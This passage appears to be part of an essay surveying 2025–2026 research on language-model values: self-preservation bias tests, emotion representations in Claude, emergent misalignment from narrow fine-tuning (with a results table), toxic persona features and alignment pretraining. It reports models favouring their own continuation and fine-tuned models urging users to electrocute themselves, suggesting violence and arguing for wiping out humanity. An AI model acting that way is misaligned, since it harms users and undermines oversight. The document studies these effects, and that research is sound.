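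*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for inconsistent decisions instead. For example, a model might recommend replacing an old program with a better one, but recommend keeping the old one when the model itself is the old program. This would show that the model is biased towards itself, but not where the bias came from, since people also make excuses for keeping their jobs.

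### Emotions inside a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation, and recorded the activity that accompanied each emotion. These patterns also appeared when no one named the emotion. For example, they changed when a user reported taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller instead of a safe one, even though the wording was otherwise the same.

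The researchers then had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity a score like a chess rating. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, that would turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered scores by 303 points.

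*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions part of this evidence. It reproduced much of the emotion detection with simple averages of word associations, which suggests the detection may pick up vocabulary rather than a deeper concept. This criticism doesn't apply to the painkiller test or the changes in preference, which are the stronger results.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the patterns arise because a model has to represent people's emotions to predict what they will write, and that it then uses these representations when playing the assistant. They do not claim that the model feels anything. If they are right, something that works like an emotion can arise without the hormones and brain regions that vertebrates inherited, though it still has an evolved source because the model learned it from humans. Researchers could test whether imitation is the whole explanation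 by training a model on text with as little emotion in it as possible, then rewarding it for completing tasks. If similar patterns appeared once the rewards began, imitation could not be the whole explanation.

### Narrow retraining that changes values broadly

Retraining experiments are closer to selective breeding for a single trait. In 2025 Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model was then asked questions unrelated to programming, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it also follows other kinds of narrow retraining. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models retrained on medical, financial or sports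 material gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27% to 35% of the time.

If the model's abilities had collapsed too, this might just be a damaged model talking nonsense. Gupta and colleagues note that Betley's team found little loss on some standard tests, but that few studies have checked a wider range of abilities. Domingues and colleagues therefore retrained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following separately from eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and hostility to humans. Their measure of the shift is

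Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of a misbehaviour before retraining and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, or half the worst possible change. The table gives averages over the datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points.

| Model | Shift towards misbehaviour | Change in ability | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
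| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Four of the models shifted by about 0.2 to 0.3 while their ability changed by less than two points. Ministral shifted most but also lost ability, so part of its score may reflect damage. Models retrained on the same prompts with good answers hardly shifted, so the shift came from the bad answers.

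The falls in coherence complicate these results because the team left incoherent answers out of the misbehaviour scores, so for some models the scores cover a smaller and perhaps unusual set of answers. Small effects also need cautious interpretation. Gupta and colleagues retrained a model on odd but harmless material and got 4.5% to 5.9% misaligned answers, but they found that the rate for identical answers could range from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the scoring method.

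The result favours the orthogonality thesis, because the models' apparent values changed a great deal while their measured ability stayed about the same. But those values were tightly linked to each other, since models trained to write bad code also became hostile to humans. Someone who saw only the finished models might think that something about intelligence makes bad values occur together.

The link between values probably comes from human writing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect largely to an internal feature representing a "toxic persona". Strengthening the feature makes a model misbehave, and suppressing it makes a misaligned model behave better. The effect also occurs in models that never had safety training, so losing that training doesn't fully explain it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and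 colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A model that learns to write harmful code may therefore become more like a character who would write it.

Rewards can cause the same change, since it also occurs when developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. Reasoning from a goal is a less likely explanation, because telling strangers to electrocute themselves doesn't obviously serve one.

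The most direct test of imitation is to change the text a model is first trained on. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. More text about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while more text about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them. The next step would be to train a model on text without villains and then retrain it on insecure code. If it wrote insecure code but expressed no hostility toward humans, the bad values that otherwise appear after such retraining would have come from human stories.

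Even then, the experiment would cover only a narrow range of values. The misaligned models behave like human villains, and none of these experiments has shown that retraining can give a capable model a lasting final goal as alien as sorting pebbles.
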